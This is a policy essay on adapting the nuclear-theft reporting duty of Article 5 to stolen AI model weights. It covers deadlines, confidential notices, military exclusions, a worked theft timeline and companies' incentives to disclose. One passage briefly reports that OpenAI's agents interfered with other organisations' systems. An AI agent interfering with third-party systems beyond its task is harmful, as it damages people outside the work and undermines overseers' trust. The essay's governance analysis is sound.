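Named contacts are the easiest part of Article 5 to copy. A contact list works for any kind of emergency, and governments can draw one up without a treaty. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends preparing tools for particular kinds of AI crisis in advance, so that states can respond without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. It also recommends channels between technical experts and policymakers. An official who receives a call about stolen weights will quickly need such an expert to judge what the model can do.

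The list must include companies, because a private developer is likely to discover the theft. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at both AI companies and the responsible government agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines. Fundamental Principle K in the Centre for International Law's copy of the amended Convention says that operators and authorities should have contingency plans for a theft and exercise them. Governments could likewise make test calls to the AI contacts from the start.

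Article 5's time limit, "as soon as possible", fits stolen weights less well. Speed matters with uranium because the thief may still be on the road, but the copying of weights may have ended days before anyone notices, so an extra hour usually makes less difference. A deadline is still useful because an embarrassed company could keep delaying its report to check more facts. Twenty-four hours from the first good evidence would allow some checking, and the company could correct its report later.

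Many countries would first need a law that makes companies report to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a duty to report serious AI incidents into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody makes it. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no such duty of their own. EU law imposes one in France and Germany, but in the other eight the government may depend on companies to report voluntarily. Article 5 itself would do poorly on the last two elements, since it has no fixed deadline and almost no penalty.

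### Why return fails

Parts of Article 5(2)(b) are of no use for weights, such as exchanging information to check the "integrity of the shipping container". The duty to return recovered material also achieves little. Police in State B can seize a server with stolen weights and send the disks back, but the developer never lost its original and the thief may have other copies.

Returning weights also creates the risk that B's intelligence service will copy them first. If B kept half of 2 kg of recovered uranium, A could find out by weighing what came back, but A has no reliable way to detect a copy of the weights. A rewritten clause should therefore require B to preserve the server's records as evidence, delete the weights afterwards, and promise not to run or copy the model. A would still have to trust B, but a clear promise would at least make secret use of the model a breach.

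The duty to assist "if requested" fits stolen weights better, because B can preserve records, question the server's owner and look for further transfers. Other states mainly need help with defence. The developer cannot monitor a stolen copy or ban its users, so it may help most by explaining what the model is good at attacking and which defences work.

### Secrecy and military use

Under Article 6, a recipient needs consent before passing on confidential information. This rule is awkward for weights because the people who can prevent harm may be hospital technicians or bank engineers. A notice should have one part that recipients may share with them and another that only named officials may see. The shared part need not name the developer or describe how the intruder got in. The IAEA's incident database already uses a two-part form.

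The exception for national law would also need to be narrower, or a government could avoid the duty by classifying the theft of any important model as secret. A limited right to withhold technical details would protect security without hiding the theft.

The military exclusion would cause similar trouble. Nuclear material for a submarine is kept apart from fuel for a power station, but the same model weights can serve a defence ministry and a law firm at the same time. If the exclusion covered any model "used or retained for military purposes", a single military customer might exempt a developer's best model from the duty. A narrower exclusion could cover only models made solely for armed forces, so that the duty still applied to commercial models.

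Even that would leave out some dangerous thefts. Gomez and colleagues propose no military exclusion of their own, but they apply the exclusions in existing laws before checking for weight theft, so a stolen military model could be excluded however dangerous it was. Governments would probably insist on excluding military models, much as they did with nuclear weapons plants.

If a foreign army's hackers stole commercial weights, the theft would raise the same dispute over the exclusion for armed forces as a missile strike on a reactor. The clause for weights should state that this exclusion covers the acts of the hackers' government and that the victim still has a duty to warn others.

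### The hours after a theft

Suppose a company in State A holds the 1-terabyte model, which is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. At 1 a.m. on Monday, an intruder using an engineer's stolen password starts copying the model to a rented server in State B at 1 gigabit per second. He finishes at about 3.13 a.m. The company notices the unusual traffic at 9 a.m. on Thursday, nearly 78 hours after he finished.

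First imagine that Article 5 applied with "model weights" in place of "nuclear material", and that copying counted as taking. Then imagine a rewritten version with these rules:

- The company must tell its government within 24 hours of having reason to believe that someone copied the weights.
- The government must immediately ask for help from any state that may hold evidence.
- Within 24 hours of the company's report, the government must send a short notice to all participating states, except one that it has good reason to suspect.

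The deadlines are only illustrations, and the table assumes that without a deadline the company waits five days before telling the government.

| Time after discovery | Under Article 5's wording | Under the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Company finds the traffic but has no duty under the treaty | The company's 24 hours begin |
| 10 hours | Company is still investigating | Company tells A, and A asks B to preserve the server's records |
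| 16 hours | A knows nothing | B finds that the intruder sent the file to two more addresses |
| 34 hours | A knows nothing | All participating states have the short notice, including distant State C |
| 5 days | Company tells A, which calls B "as soon as possible" | C's hospitals have had more than three days to strengthen their systems |
| 6 days | B finds that someone has wiped the server; C has heard nothing | A sends an update with what investigators have learned |

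The company's deadline accounts for most of the time saved. Even under Article 5's wording, B would probably have preserved the records in time if the company had called A on Thursday morning. The requirement to tell all participants matters more for C, because under Article 5, A could have decided in good faith that B was the only state concerned, as the evidence pointed only to B.

Neither version would have prevented the copying, which ended three days before anyone knew about it. A limit on outgoing data would have done more to prevent the theft. At 10 megabits per second, the intruder would have copied only about 36% of the file by Thursday morning, when the company could have cut him off. He probably couldn't have done much with an incomplete set of weights. The notice would then have warned other developers about an attempted theft, and notices of that kind are the most likely to prevent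 a theft.

### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that undermine the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Governments can control the plutonium or enriched uranium that bomb-makers need, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and even advanced chips reach buyers through smuggling. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI models can improve in small steps.

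Their most relevant point for weights is that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. They also worry that working on an IAEA for AI would leave governments less time to develop standards for particular uses. They prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model.

Helen Toner makes a related case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues for making good use of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Society can use that time to strengthen its defences instead of trying to prevent the capability from ever spreading.

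The best defence of borrowing from nuclear law is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and uranium are not closely similar. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. She accepts many of the differences, including that AI is software, that private companies dominate it and that governments disagree about its risks. One work in her review concludes that the spread of released weights has no direct nuclear parallel. But she finds that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, show what will not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

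Some proposals depend on a closer similarity between AI and nuclear material. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules on advanced AI, with computing power as the basis for control. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes inspectors who would visit large data centres and check, among other things, that nobody was carrying weights out on thumb drives. The objections from Horowitz and Kahn apply most strongly to these two proposals because both require something that outsiders can find and inspect.

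The objections apply less strongly to a duty to inform. A government can warn others about a stolen model even if it cannot stop the model from spreading, and the warning may be more valuable for that reason. A warning would also support Toner's approach, because a theft can end an adaptation buffer early, and defenders who do not know about the theft will think they have more time than they do.

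The objections explain why particular parts of Article 5 fail for stolen model weights. The duty to return material depends on the amount being limited, and the definition of nuclear material depends on a clear physical line. Neither condition holds for AI models. Article 5's way of choosing which states are concerned also works best when a thief has to travel.

A stronger objection to borrowing from Article 5 may be that better precedents exist. The World Health Organization's rules deal with disease, which, like stolen weights, multiplies, crosses borders unnoticed and cannot be returned. They name a few diseases that a state must always report, which seems closer to what weights need than having to work out which states are concerned. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents provides for contacts who are always available and lists what a message must contain. Article 5's distinctive but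 narrower contribution is to show that governments have accepted a duty to report a theft before any harm occurs, even though the news may reveal their own poor security.

### Whether anyone would break the silence

Companies and governments may keep quiet about a theft. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers usually see an AI danger first and have the least incentive to report it. A company that admits its best model was stolen may lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators. Its government may fear embarrassment, or may want to watch the thieves without alerting them.

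Related cases offer some evidence that companies are reluctant to disclose. Khanna had to ask the five companies for data on attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, which suggests that Congress did not already have it. After OpenAI's agents interfered with other organisations' systems, the company said it had notified dozens of third parties and would continue on a rolling basis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, accused it of disclosing the incidents too slowly, though he accepted that there were too many to sort through at once. These incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they show that even a company that has begun to disclose may do so slowly.

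METR's decision to publish both its incidents is evidence against this. But METR is a testing organisation that had lost credits, so its decision may not show what a developer would do after losing its most valuable product.

The usual reply is that confidential notices would cost the sender less. A company that weighs only its own losses will report a theft when

cost of reporting < chance that the theft becomes known anyway × extra cost of having hidden it.

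Suppose a public notice would cost the company $100 million and a confidential one $20 million. If the company hides the theft and the news comes out, it loses an extra $300 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $30 million, so the company would send a confidential notice but not a public one. With a 5% chance, the expected cost falls to $15 million, and the company would send neither.

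Confidentiality can therefore change the decision only when hiding the theft carries a real risk of discovery. That risk may be small for weights, because the theft leaves the original file in place and the thief has no reason to speak. Whistle-blower protection would raise the risk, as would inspections like those Brundage describes, if the inspectors could examine security logs.

Reciprocity gives states only a limited incentive to report thefts. A state that shares its own thefts hopes to hear about others', but a state that stays silent receives the same warnings, because the others cannot tell whether it has had no thefts or hidden them. Reciprocity works better if a state caught hiding a theft loses access to future notices, along with its companies. In the example with a 5% chance of discovery, an exclusion worth $100 million would raise the expected cost of silence to $20 million,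 the same as the cost of a confidential notice. A slightly larger penalty would make reporting cheaper than silence.

Governments could also make reporting less risky for companies. Gomez and colleagues point to civil aviation, where investigations of near-misses follow a no-blame principle. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt notice of stolen weights as evidence against the company, but still punish it for concealing a theft or failing to fix the security weakness. Without those penalties, a careless developer could avoid punishment by sending a notice.

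Deciding how many states to tell involves a harder trade-off. A secret sent to more than a hundred governments is unlikely to stay secret, especially if the news could move a company's share price. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety co-operation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A short notice exposes much less than a shared security system would, but the technical details might have to go only to a small group. Other countries would then know that a dangerous model had been stolen, but not much about how to recognise it.

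As with Article 5, outsiders could not tell whether anyone was using a confidential system unless the participants published how many notices they had sent. But because there are only a few leading developers, a count for each country might identify the victim, so the participants would have to publish one total for the whole group.
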